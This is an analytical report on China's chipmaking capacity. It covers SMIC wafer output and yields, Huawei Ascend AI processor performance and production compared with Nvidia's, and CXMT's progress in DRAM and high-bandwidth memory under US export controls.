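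The Chinese state also pays, mainly through investment. By March 2026, Big Fund III, a state-backed semiconductor fund of about $47.5 billion, had directed new money towards lithography and chip-design software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*. That money is meant to create Chinese substitutes for foreign tools and does not directly pay for SMIC's bad dies. In the same article, senior figures from SMIC and other Chinese chip companies complain that China spreads public funding over too many competing projects.

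James wrote in 2023 that China's "socialist market economy" could ignore the profit motive and increase production if it wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security. A subsidy could plausibly cover a $590 die as easily as a $236 one, at least in the quantities SMIC makes, but it would not add scanner time.

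## How far do China's AI processors lag, in performance and in number?

Low output hurts Huawei most in its AI processors, which it sells as Ascend. A phone needs one processor, but companies train large AI models on tens of thousands of AI processors, and each AI processor has a large die that a single defect can ruin. Huawei trails Nvidia, the American market leader, in both the speed of its processors and the number it can make. Even on assumptions that favour Huawei, it made less than a fifth as many AI processors as Nvidia in 2025, with about a twentieth of the total computing power.

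### One chip against another

AI processors mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers. Their speed depends on how many of these operations they complete each second and on how many bits they use for each number, because a 4-bit number needs far less circuitry than a 16-bit one. American export rules combine the two in a measure called total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula, which amounts to:

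TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. The other important measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and the HBM beside it, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data.

| Processor | First sold | Process | Area of logic dies | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
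| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | TSMC 7nm | 826 mm² | 5,000 | 1.6 to 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC 4nm-class | 814 mm² | 15,800 | 3.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 7nm-class, TSMC and SMIC | about 665 mm² | about 6,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | TSMC 4nm-class | 814 mm² | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 7nm-class, TSMC and SMIC | about 1,330 mm² (two dies) | 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2025 | TSMC 4nm-class | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 40,000 | 8 TB/s |
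| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | TSMC 4nm-class | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 56,000 | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | SMIC N+3 | – | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |

Most of these figures are the makers' own ratings, rounded. The Ascend die areas are outside estimates. The 950PR's TPP is calculated from the figure of up to 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, and its bandwidth is the figure Huawei planned in 2025.

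The 910C has about 80% of the H200's TPP, but it needs two large dies to reach that. It delivers a little under half as much TPP per square millimetre of logic as the H200, which TSMC makes on a process roughly two generations newer. Huawei's design is not the main problem, since its 7nm-class dies have a higher TPP per square millimetre than the A100, the last Nvidia AI chip made at 7nm. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire ranked the 910B and 910C among the most powerful 7nm chips ever made and argued that further gains at that node would be hard to find.

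In practice the 910C performs below its rating. Researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100. Software and reliability probably account for much of the difference. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its users on Western hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% of them trained on Western chips.

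The best American chips had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best in late 2025, and McGuire expects the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. One reason is that Huawei's new 950 series for 2026 has a lower TPP than the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful processors, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910-series dies.

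Part of the decline reflects the 950PR's focus on inference, which means running a finished model. Developers increasingly do this with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and the 910C has no built-in support for these formats in floating-point arithmetic, the kind AI models normally use. The 910C has a higher TPP because of its 16-bit speed, but a customer who works at 4 bits may get more from the newer chip.

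At equal precision, the 950PR is about half as fast as the H100. The H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, while the 950PR reaches that rate only on 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR's performance between the H100's and the H200's, but that comparison relies on the same change of format. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody can verify a claim that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, because the H20 does not support the 4-bit format.

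### Which dies came from TSMC

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until American rules stopped it in 2020. In 2023 and 2024 it made dies for the 910B and 910C, in breach of export controls. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million and call the stockpile a "die bank". A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two.

SMIC made the other 910-series dies in a 7nm-class process. N+3 reached the market only in late 2025, so the process was N+1 or, more probably, N+2. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3.

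Huawei's sales are weak evidence of SMIC's output, because the bank of dies made by TSMC could have covered them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses two dies and the other processors use one, so the 2025 total needs about 1.46 million dies. Even if almost half of the 2024 processors were 910Cs, that year needed no more than about 760,000. The two years together therefore needed at most about 2.2 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied.

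TSMC could therefore have made the logic dies for nearly every Ascend that Huawei shipped in those two years, allowing for some losses in testing and packaging. It probably did not make them all, because Patel and colleagues believe SMIC was producing in volume by 2025. They estimated that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that many would go unused for lack of memory. Ascend sales up to the end of 2025 are poor evidence of what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about June 2026, so 2026 is the first year in which Huawei has had to rely mainly on Chinese fabs.

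### Joining more chips together

Huawei compensates for slower processors by connecting more of them. Processors that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and they are idle while they wait for data. According to Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of traditional servers. Faster links between processors can recover some of that time.

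Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C chips, spread over twelve racks, into one large machine. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 chips in a single rack. In 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's system reaches about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with about 180 for Nvidia's.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
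|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Computing rate, 16-bit | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Power | – | – | nearly 4 |

Huawei's system uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same amount of calculation, based on dividing the power ratio from Tom's Hardware by the ratio of computing rates. China can probably supply the extra electricity, since McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

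The number of processors needed is a more serious problem. To match the computing rate of one NVL72, Huawei needs about 230 of its 910C processors, which contain 460 large dies. These systems also need switches to carry data, and Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes Huawei's switch chips for shell companies. They also believe TSMC makes Huawei's data-centre CPU on a 5nm process. If so, these chips use none of SMIC's capacity, but a well-enforced ban would add them to SMIC's workload.

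Huawei claims to have deployed more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, the hardware that CloudMatrix 384 runs on. If each has its full 384 processors, together they contain more than 384,000 910C chips. McGuire calculates that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 such systems by 2027, even on his most generous assumptions, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 comparable racks.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, holds 8,192 processors. Huawei announced on 17 September 2026 that it was in "large-scale commercial use". But at the same conference, Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu told journalists that the SuperPoDs built on the 950DT, the training version of the chip, were still in testing, according to the Chinese news report *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (凤凰网, 2026).

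The report also describes a cluster of 256,000 processors that Huawei was deploying and testing. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip division, said Chinese AI laboratories would need clusters of this size to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. He also called 200,000 processors a fairly conservative estimate of what the power supply of a single Chinese data-centre campus could support.

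If the 950DT has the same TPP as the 950PR, Huawei's cluster of 256,000 950DTs would equal about 130,000 H200s. xAI's Colossus, the world's largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Huawei's cluster would have about two-thirds of the computing rate that Colossus reached a year and a half earlier. It would use a third as many processors as the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

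### From wafers to processors

SMIC does not publish its output of advanced chips, but a few assumptions give a rough idea of how many Ascends it could make:

processors a year = 12 × (wafers a month − wafers for phones) × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

The first number is the most disputed. Patel and colleagues called 45,000 wafers a month a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity for 7nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, who put Chinese output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Some of these sources said Beijing wanted another 500,000 by 2030.

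Part of the gap may come from the difference between capacity and output, because a fab with machines for 45,000 wafers may process far fewer while it is still starting up a line. Both numbers are small compared with SMIC's total shipments. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 200-millimetre wafers in the second quarter of 2026, which is about 430,000 300-millimetre wafers a month.

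The formula in the previous section gives 80 dies of 665 square millimetres per wafer. At a yield of 40%, the figure industry insiders gave the Hindustan Times for advanced chips made with older lithography, 32 of them work, enough for 16 910C processors. The same wafer could hold about 360 working phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner put at about 140 square millimetres.

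Huawei has to choose between the two. If it needs 40 million phone processors a year, making them takes about 110,000 wafers, or 9,200 a month.

| Step | Low estimate of wafers | High estimate of wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Wafers for phones | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Wafers left for AI processors | 10,800 | 35,800 |
| Working AI dies a month | 346,000 | 1.1 million |
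| 910Cs a year, two dies each | 2.1 million | 6.9 million |

These are upper limits, because they assume that all remaining wafers go to Huawei's AI processors. SMIC also makes chips for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, and uses wafers to develop new processes. Yield matters even more. If only 20% of the large dies work, the same defects also ruin more phone chips, and the low estimate falls to about 900,000 910Cs a year.

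Patel and colleagues were probably mistaken in writing that 20,000 wafers a month could give millions of Ascend dies per month, since that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies even with a perfect yield. The claim works if it refers to a year.

They reported that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its advanced capacity, because small phone chips were better business when yields were poor. They saw no strategic reason for Huawei to keep making so many phone processors, since other Chinese phone brands, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still buy theirs from TSMC. Huawei does have a commercial reason, because its phones depend on its own processors.

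### Why the published estimates differ

| Source of the estimate | Year | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 200,000 | 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made |
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped, including TSMC dies |
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips China would make |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Huawei's AI chips |
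| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, including TSMC dies |
| McGuire | 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | median and aggressive cases |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910Cs, if no HBM is smuggled in |
| McGuire | 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | median and aggressive cases |
| Tom's Hardware | 2026 | about 750,000 | 950PRs that Huawei aimed to make |

Some of these forecasters estimated how many processors China could make itself, and others how many Huawei could sell, which includes those built from its stockpile of TSMC-made dies. The count also depends on the stage of production, since a fab may complete a million dies that never become processors because there is no HBM to package with them. A 910B counts as one processor, although it has half the computing power of a 910C.

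McGuire appears to misreport a forecast in his table of assumptions. He attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, and describes his aggressive case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimate. But three months earlier, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast 805,000 for 2025. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026, when they expected Huawei's stock of foreign memory to have run out. McGuire's aggressive case for 2025 therefore roughly matches an estimate that was already public.

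The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much memory China can produce. Patel and colleagues assumed that China's main maker of memory chips could supply HBM for no more than 300,000 910Cs. But the 950PR entered mass production in March with HBM that Wccftech describes as locally produced. If Huawei has come near its target of 750,000 950PRs, that forecast was too low, even though the 950PR is slower, because 750,000 950PRs equal about 380,000 H200s in performance, while 300,000 910Cs equal 240,000.

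Market share is a weaker guide to output. Xu claimed in September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. *Stack battles* (2026), a policy paper published in July, explains that American export controls and other restrictions and incentives create a captive market for Huawei's chips. Huawei can lead that market while making far fewer processors than customers want.

### Where the 5.3% comes from

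Del Sozzo and colleagues put the production capacity of Huawei and other Chinese firms at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and forecast 2.2% for 2027. They take these figures from McGuire's study, whose text rounds them to 5% and 2%. The Wire China also attributes the 5.3% figure to McGuire.

The figure compares the total computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia each produce in a year, not production capacity, and it covers only those two companies. McGuire calculated each total by multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each. The figure comes from his aggressive case. In his median case, Huawei made less than 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, and the percentage falls to 1% by 2027. A large part of Huawei's 2025 total also came from TSMC's dies, so the 2025 percentage overstates what Chinese fabs achieved.

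His 2025 number can be checked by converting both companies' chips to H200 equivalents. The aggressive case assumes Huawei makes 800,000 910Cs, each equal to 0.8 of an H200, for a total of 640,000. For Nvidia, he assumes 4.5 million chips, 20% from the H100 and H200 generation and 80% from the next one, Blackwell. If all the Blackwell chips were B200s, each equal to about 2.5 H200s, Nvidia's total would be about 10 million and Huawei's would be 6.4% of that. If they were all B300s, each equal to about 3.5 H200s, Huawei's total would be 4.7% of Nvidia's, and a mixture of the two gives 5.3%.

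Splitting the gap into the number of chips and the power of each shows why the share falls so quickly.

| Aggressive case | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 800,000 | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 10.1 million |
| Nvidia's lead in number | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Nvidia's lead in average power per chip | 3.4 times | 18 times |
| Huawei's share of computing power | 5.3% | 2.2% |

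Huawei catches up in number in this scenario because McGuire assumes its output grows fivefold. Its share still falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. The 2027 forecast therefore depends less on how many wafers SMIC can make than on whether Huawei's chips stay at the level of the 950.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Huawei's output seems to be behind the aggressive case, which assumed a million 910Cs and a million 950s, together equivalent to about 1.3 million H200s, or 4% of Nvidia's output. The 750,000 950PRs in Huawei's plan would be equivalent to only about 1.2%. If Huawei also made half a million 910Cs, its share would be about 2.4%, close to the median case. Xu said in September that the number of 950PRs available on the market was not very large. Huawei's AI chip revenue is growing faster than these output figures suggest, from $7.5 billion to a forecast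 $12 billion, but revenue depends on prices as well as output.

Huawei has moved faster on chip quality than McGuire assumed. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei brought forward the training version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters. McGuire had expected the 960 in late 2027 and left it out of that year's output. Huawei plans for the 960 to slightly outperform the H200, which would make it about twice as powerful as a 950. If half of the four million chips in McGuire's 2027 case were 960s, Huawei's share would be about 3.3% instead of 2.2%, and Nvidia would still have thirty times as much computing power.

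Including other companies does not change the comparison between Huawei and Nvidia much. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon would add 12% to Huawei's total, while Google's AI chips would add 34% to Nvidia's.

Imports could matter more than any of these differences. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. McGuire considers a case in which China gets three million of them in 2026. Together they would have more than twice the computing power of all the AI processors Huawei makes that year in his aggressive case.

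### SMIC's processes at Hua Hong

A second Chinese foundry is preparing to make 7nm-class chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government is making SMIC license N+2 and N+3 to Huali Microelectronics (HLMC), part of the Hua Hong group. They do not name a source, and neither company has confirmed the report.

In a different but compatible account, three people told Reuters that Huawei was working with Hua Hong on 7nm technology, according to The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing*. Dawn reports that Huali began its research in 2025 at a factory called Fab 6, with help from equipment suppliers including SiCarrier, and planned a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, was using the line to make prototypes. The Decoder's headline goes further than its text, which describes a company preparing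 for production. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware still called SMIC the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7nm-class logic.

Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, has taken over Huali. It planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for technical upgrades and research at Huali. Chen (2026), in *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*, reports that in September Hua Hong Semiconductor completed the share issue that paid for 97.5% of Huali.

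With only 3,000 wafers a month and a 40% yield, Huali could make dies for about 576,000 910Cs a year. A new line would probably start well below that yield, and SMIC's experience suggests that improving it would take years. A licence would shorten the work by giving Huali's engineers working recipes, though they would still have to adapt these to their own machines.

Huawei is building fabs too. Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and operates several factories through companies close to it, and cite reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. They also estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. There is no public evidence yet that these fabs produce Ascend dies in volume. Still, Ahmad and Wagner reasonably argue that sanctions aimed at SMIC become less effective as its knowledge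 spreads to other companies.

### What limits output now

HBM was the main limit on production in 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would make more dies than Huawei could package, and that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. They also noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. The wafer calculation above is also consistent with memory being the limit. Even at a poor yield, the low estimate of SMIC's output would be enough for about 900,000 910Cs, more than any published estimate of Huawei's 2025 production.

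It is less clear what limited output by late 2026. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand, without attributing the shortage to wafers or memory. SMIC ran its fabs at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, and its co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said it could not meet all demand. But he attributed the surge in demand mostly to other chips that AI data centres need, such as power-management parts, which SMIC makes on older processes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November Zhao passed on an industry forecast of a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that could last until mid or late 2028. That forecast also covers far more than 7nm chips.

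The move to N+3 could make wafers scarce again. The 910C and Huawei's phone processors of 2023 and 2024 could use N+2, but the 950PR and the Kirin 9030 both need N+3, which SMIC has had in volume production for only about a year. If each 950PR contains two dies as large as the 910C's, 750,000 of them would take about 3,900 wafers a month at a 40% yield and 7,800 at 20%. Phones would need about 9,000 more if every Kirin moved to N+3. Together they would need 13,000 to 17,000 wafers a month, which is most of the output Nikkei's sources reported but less than a third of the capacity Patel and colleagues expected for 2026.

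## Has the same method worked for memory chips?

Quadruple patterning has brought Chinese memory makers closer to the leading companies than it has brought SMIC. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, announced in September 2026 that it had begun mass production on a process with some lines about as fine as its rivals' best. It also runs at least six times as many wafers a month as SMIC is thought to run at 7nm and below. CXMT has had much less success with HBM, which depends on drilling, thinning and joining chips as well as on printing fine lines.

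### Why memory suits spacers better than logic does

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to the chip's wiring. Wires called wordlines switch on the transistors one row at a time, and bitlines, which cross the wordlines, carry the charge out. A chip repeats this cell billions of times, so its densest layers are mostly long parallel lines of one width at one pitch, which is what spacers produce. Quadruple patterning fixes the wire widths, which is awkward for logic but harmless in an array where all the wires should match. The fab still has to cut the lines that form the active areas, the strips of silicon that hold the transistors, but these cuts repeat in a regular pattern, whereas in logic they fall wherever the circuit needs them.

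SemiWiki reports that in G4, CXMT's fourth-generation process, the active areas have a pitch of 29.8 nanometres, the wordlines 41.7 and the bitlines 47.9. One round of spacers can reach a pitch of 38 to 40 nanometres on an immersion scanner, so of these three layers only the active areas needed a second round.

Memory makers can also repair their chips. They build spare rows and columns into each array, test the cells, and redirect the address of a faulty row to a spare. Suppose a die has one defect on average, the arrays cover 60% of its area, and spares can fix every fault there. Without repair, exp(−1), or 37%, of the dies would work. With repair, only defects in the other 40% of the area matter, and the yield rises to exp(−0.4), or 67%. Real repair does less, because spares run out and some defects disable a whole block. But a typical fault in a memory chip uses up only a spare row, while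 the maker of an AI processor has to switch off an entire core.

### CXMT's fifth-generation process

CXMT's new G5 process has an active-area half-pitch of 11.95 nanometres (a pitch of 23.9), which the company attributes to quadruple patterning, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (2026). The first exposure therefore needs a pitch of about 96 nanometres, four times the final one, which is well within the reach of an immersion scanner. The first G5 products are two 24-gigabit LPDDR5X chips, a low-power DRAM for phones, with 50% more capacity than their predecessors.

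The capacitors may have been harder to make than the lines. As a cell shrinks, its capacitor has to become deeper to hold enough charge, and those in G5 are 45 times as deep as they are wide. At that ratio, a hole 25 nanometres across would be more than a micrometre deep. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone*, such proportions make etching, deposition and mechanical stability harder, and the South Korean memory maker SK hynix expects ratios above 100 once DRAM dimensions fall below 10 nanometres.

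These are all CXMT's own figures. Jeongdong Choe, a senior fellow at TechInsights, said in Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) that the firm had measured a smallest active half-pitch of 14.8 nanometres on G4 but had not yet analysed G5. CXMT has not published G5's yield or cost per bit. In a company notice reported by 凤凰网, it acknowledged that the yield would take time to improve and that G5 products had not yet reached large-scale sales. "Mass production" here means that the line is running and selling some chips.

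### How close is G5 to Samsung, SK hynix and Micron?

The industry labels its recent DRAM generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. The American memory maker Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. According to *Micron Unveils 1α DRAM Process Node* (Hertz, 2021), such names refer to half the pitch of the active areas, but a label like "12nm-class" covers a range and companies measure it differently.

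The Chinese technology article *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (虎嗅网, 2026) puts SK hynix's 1b process at about 12 to 13 nanometres with four EUV layers, and its 1c process at about 11 to 12 nanometres with five or six. On that scale, CXMT's G5 falls in the 1c range without using EUV. 凤凰网 also describes G5 as a match for Samsung's 12nm-class process.

G5 compares less favorably when judged by CXMT's claim that it produces at least 50% more dies per wafer than G4, counted as 8-gigabit dies and before losses to defects. Ahmad and Wagner judge G4 roughly equal in density to other makers' 1z, so G5 should hold about 1.5 times as many bits per wafer as 1z. Micron's *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* reports a 28% gain in bit density for 1α and over 30% more bits per wafer for 1γ than for 1β. Even if 1β were no denser than 1α, 1γ would hold 1.28 × 1.3, or 1.66, times as many bits as 1z, which would put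 G5 at about 90% of 1γ's density. The gap is wider if 1β was denser than 1α, or if Hertz's figure of 40% for 1α is more accurate. CXMT's 50% is a minimum, so a larger true gain could close some of the gap.

CXMT's claimed gain in dies suggests that the other layers shrank too. Reducing the half-pitch from 14.8 to 11.95 nanometres in both directions would fit about 53% more cells into the same area, which is close to the claimed gain. If the wordlines and bitlines shrank in the same proportion, their pitches are now about 34 and 39 nanometres. The wordlines would then also need quadruple patterning, and the bitlines would be at the limit of double patterning, so G5 would cost more per wafer than G4.

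TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* describes Micron's 1β, one generation before the newest, as a process without EUV. Micron had free access to equipment and still chose multi-patterning, which makes working without EUV less remarkable in DRAM. Like SMIC's first 7nm chips, G5 repeats what a foreign company had already done with the same kind of scanner.

G5 is nevertheless far beyond the American threshold for DRAM, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. SemiWiki lists the feature size of CXMT's third generation as 18.0 nanometres and that of G4 as 16.0. CXMT has thus moved two generations past the threshold while the October 2022 rule was in force. Graphien forecast that the 2023 scanner rules would probably block such DRAM, but this did not apply to CXMT, which could also use scanners it already owned.

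CXMT says a product on its sixth-generation platform has completed validation as an engineering sample. Its president expects a first "4F²" product by the end of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Today's DRAM cells occupy about six squares of side F, the smallest feature size. Standing the transistor upright reduces this to four, which would save a third of the cell's area without printing finer lines. TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* suggests that 10 nanometres may be the last node for the six-square cell, so CXMT's foreign rivals will need a new design too.

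### Cost and quantity

Analysts quoted in the Taiwanese news report *長鑫DRAM產量大躍進 第五代技術平台裸晶數量提升50% 有助擴大市占* (聯合新聞網, 2026) expect G5 to take 12 to 18 months to match G4's yield of about 90%. G4 took about nine months to rise from 80% to that level.

If G5 fits 1.5 times as many dies on a wafer as G4, its yield has to exceed 60% (G4's 90% ÷ 1.5) for each wafer to produce more working memory. If a G5 wafer costs, say, 20% more to process, the yield has to exceed 72% before each working chip becomes cheaper. CXMT may be below either figure for now. 虎嗅网 reports industry estimates that the company's cost per bit is still higher than the three leaders'.

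CXMT's accounts show how high memory prices can hide the cost of an inefficient process. Its draft prospectus from December 2025 gives gross margins of −3.7% in 2022, −2.2% in 2023, 5.0% in 2024 and 12.7% in the first half of 2025. CXMT attributes these margins partly to heavy depreciation and partly to a technological gap with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. In the first half of 2026 the margin on its main business was 84.8%, according to Tom's Hardware. Costs cannot have fallen that fast, so most of the change must come from the worldwide memory shortage, which raised prices for every manufacturer enough to make even an inefficient process profitable. CXMT's average selling price fell by 44% in 2023, according to the prospectus, and another fall like that would expose the extra cost of multi-patterning.

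CXMT's output is large. 聯合新聞網 puts its three fabs at 280,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, with about 350,000 planned by the end of 2026, compared with roughly 385,000 for Micron. Its share of worldwide DRAM revenue rose from about 4% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the prospectus, to 9.5% a year later, according to TrendForce. Ahmad and Wagner found DRAM from both CXMT and Samsung in the 16-gigabyte Pro Max versions of Huawei's flagship Kirin 9030 phones.

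### What high-bandwidth memory needs besides fine lines

An HBM stack consists of eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. The manufacturer etches thousands of deep, narrow holes into each die and fills them with metal to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafers thin so that the vias reach the other side, then aligns, stacks and bonds the dies. CXMT chose a bonding method that SK hynix also uses, according to ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. In this method, the manufacturer tacks each die in place with heat, joins the whole stack in one heating step, and fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound.

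The benefit is high bandwidth. HBM3E, the second-newest generation on sale, has a 1,024-bit connection that runs at up to 9.6 billion transfers a second, so each stack can transfer up to about 1.2 terabytes a second.

Making HBM doesn't require the newest lithography. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* noted in 2024 that the leading companies often make it with established DRAM processes, and CXMT builds its HBM3 from G4 dies. But each extra layer is another chance to ruin the stack. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites Reuters' sources, who put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK hynix. If all the losses occurred during stacking and each stack had eight layers, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time and a 70% yield would mean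 96%, so a modest difference per layer would be enough to produce the gap.

American controls apply to chipmaking tools as well as to HBM. CXMT's DRAM is past the threshold, so the end-use rule covers the American etching and deposition machines that CXMT buys. Even so, in 2024 Applied Materials and Lam Research, two American equipment makers, received licences to supply CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware. The December 2024 rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, covering HBM, equipment and the related software and technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

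Stacking may be harder to control than making the dies. The end-use rule depends on what each building makes, so a plant that only thins, stacks and bonds finished dies may fall outside it, though it would still need licences for any listed machine. CXMT is building such a plant in Shanghai.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

Reports of Chinese HBM production have repeatedly been premature. In August 2024 DigiTimes reported that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2, an older generation, but in November 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had aimed to start mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April ZDNet Korea reported that the company was still ordering materials in sample quantities.

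CXMT has nevertheless moved on to HBM3E and sent samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. One of Reuters' sources expected limited production by the end of December. The chips performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E, according to one source. SK hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024 and have since moved on to HBM4. People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

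CXMT is going ahead at these yields because its customers have few alternatives. Reuters' sources said HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

Huawei is the exception, though it is unclear who makes its memory. Its Ascend 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM that Huawei designed itself, but the company has no memory fab and does not name the manufacturer. A Chinese maker could be producing the HBM in small volumes, or a Chinese company could be stacking dies that someone else made.

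A rough calculation suggests that China has enough DRAM wafers for the 750,000 processors Huawei is targeting. They would need 84 million gigabytes of memory, or 42 million dies of 16 gigabits. If each die covers 134 square millimetres, twice the area of CXMT's ordinary 16-gigabit die, about 470 fit on a wafer. The processors would then take some 7,400 wafers a month with no losses. At a yield of 25% they would take about 30,000, a tenth of CXMT's capacity. The shortage therefore lies mainly in stacking and yield, and more lithography scanners would do little to relieve it.

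### YMTC and flash memory

Flash memory relies even less on fine lines. YMTC gains density by stacking more layers of cells. The fab deposits the layers as alternating films, then etches narrow holes through the whole stack and lines them with the materials that store charge. A scanner prints the pattern of holes once for each stack, so the cells in every layer come from the same exposure. The difficult parts are keeping hundreds of films even and etching a straight hole through them, so controls on deposition and etching matter more to YMTC than controls on lithography.

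YMTC is well past the American threshold of 128 layers. Its newest die has 294 gate layers, 267 of which store data, according to Choe, and most of what the company ships has 160 or 232. Its share of world flash revenue rose from 9% to 14% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

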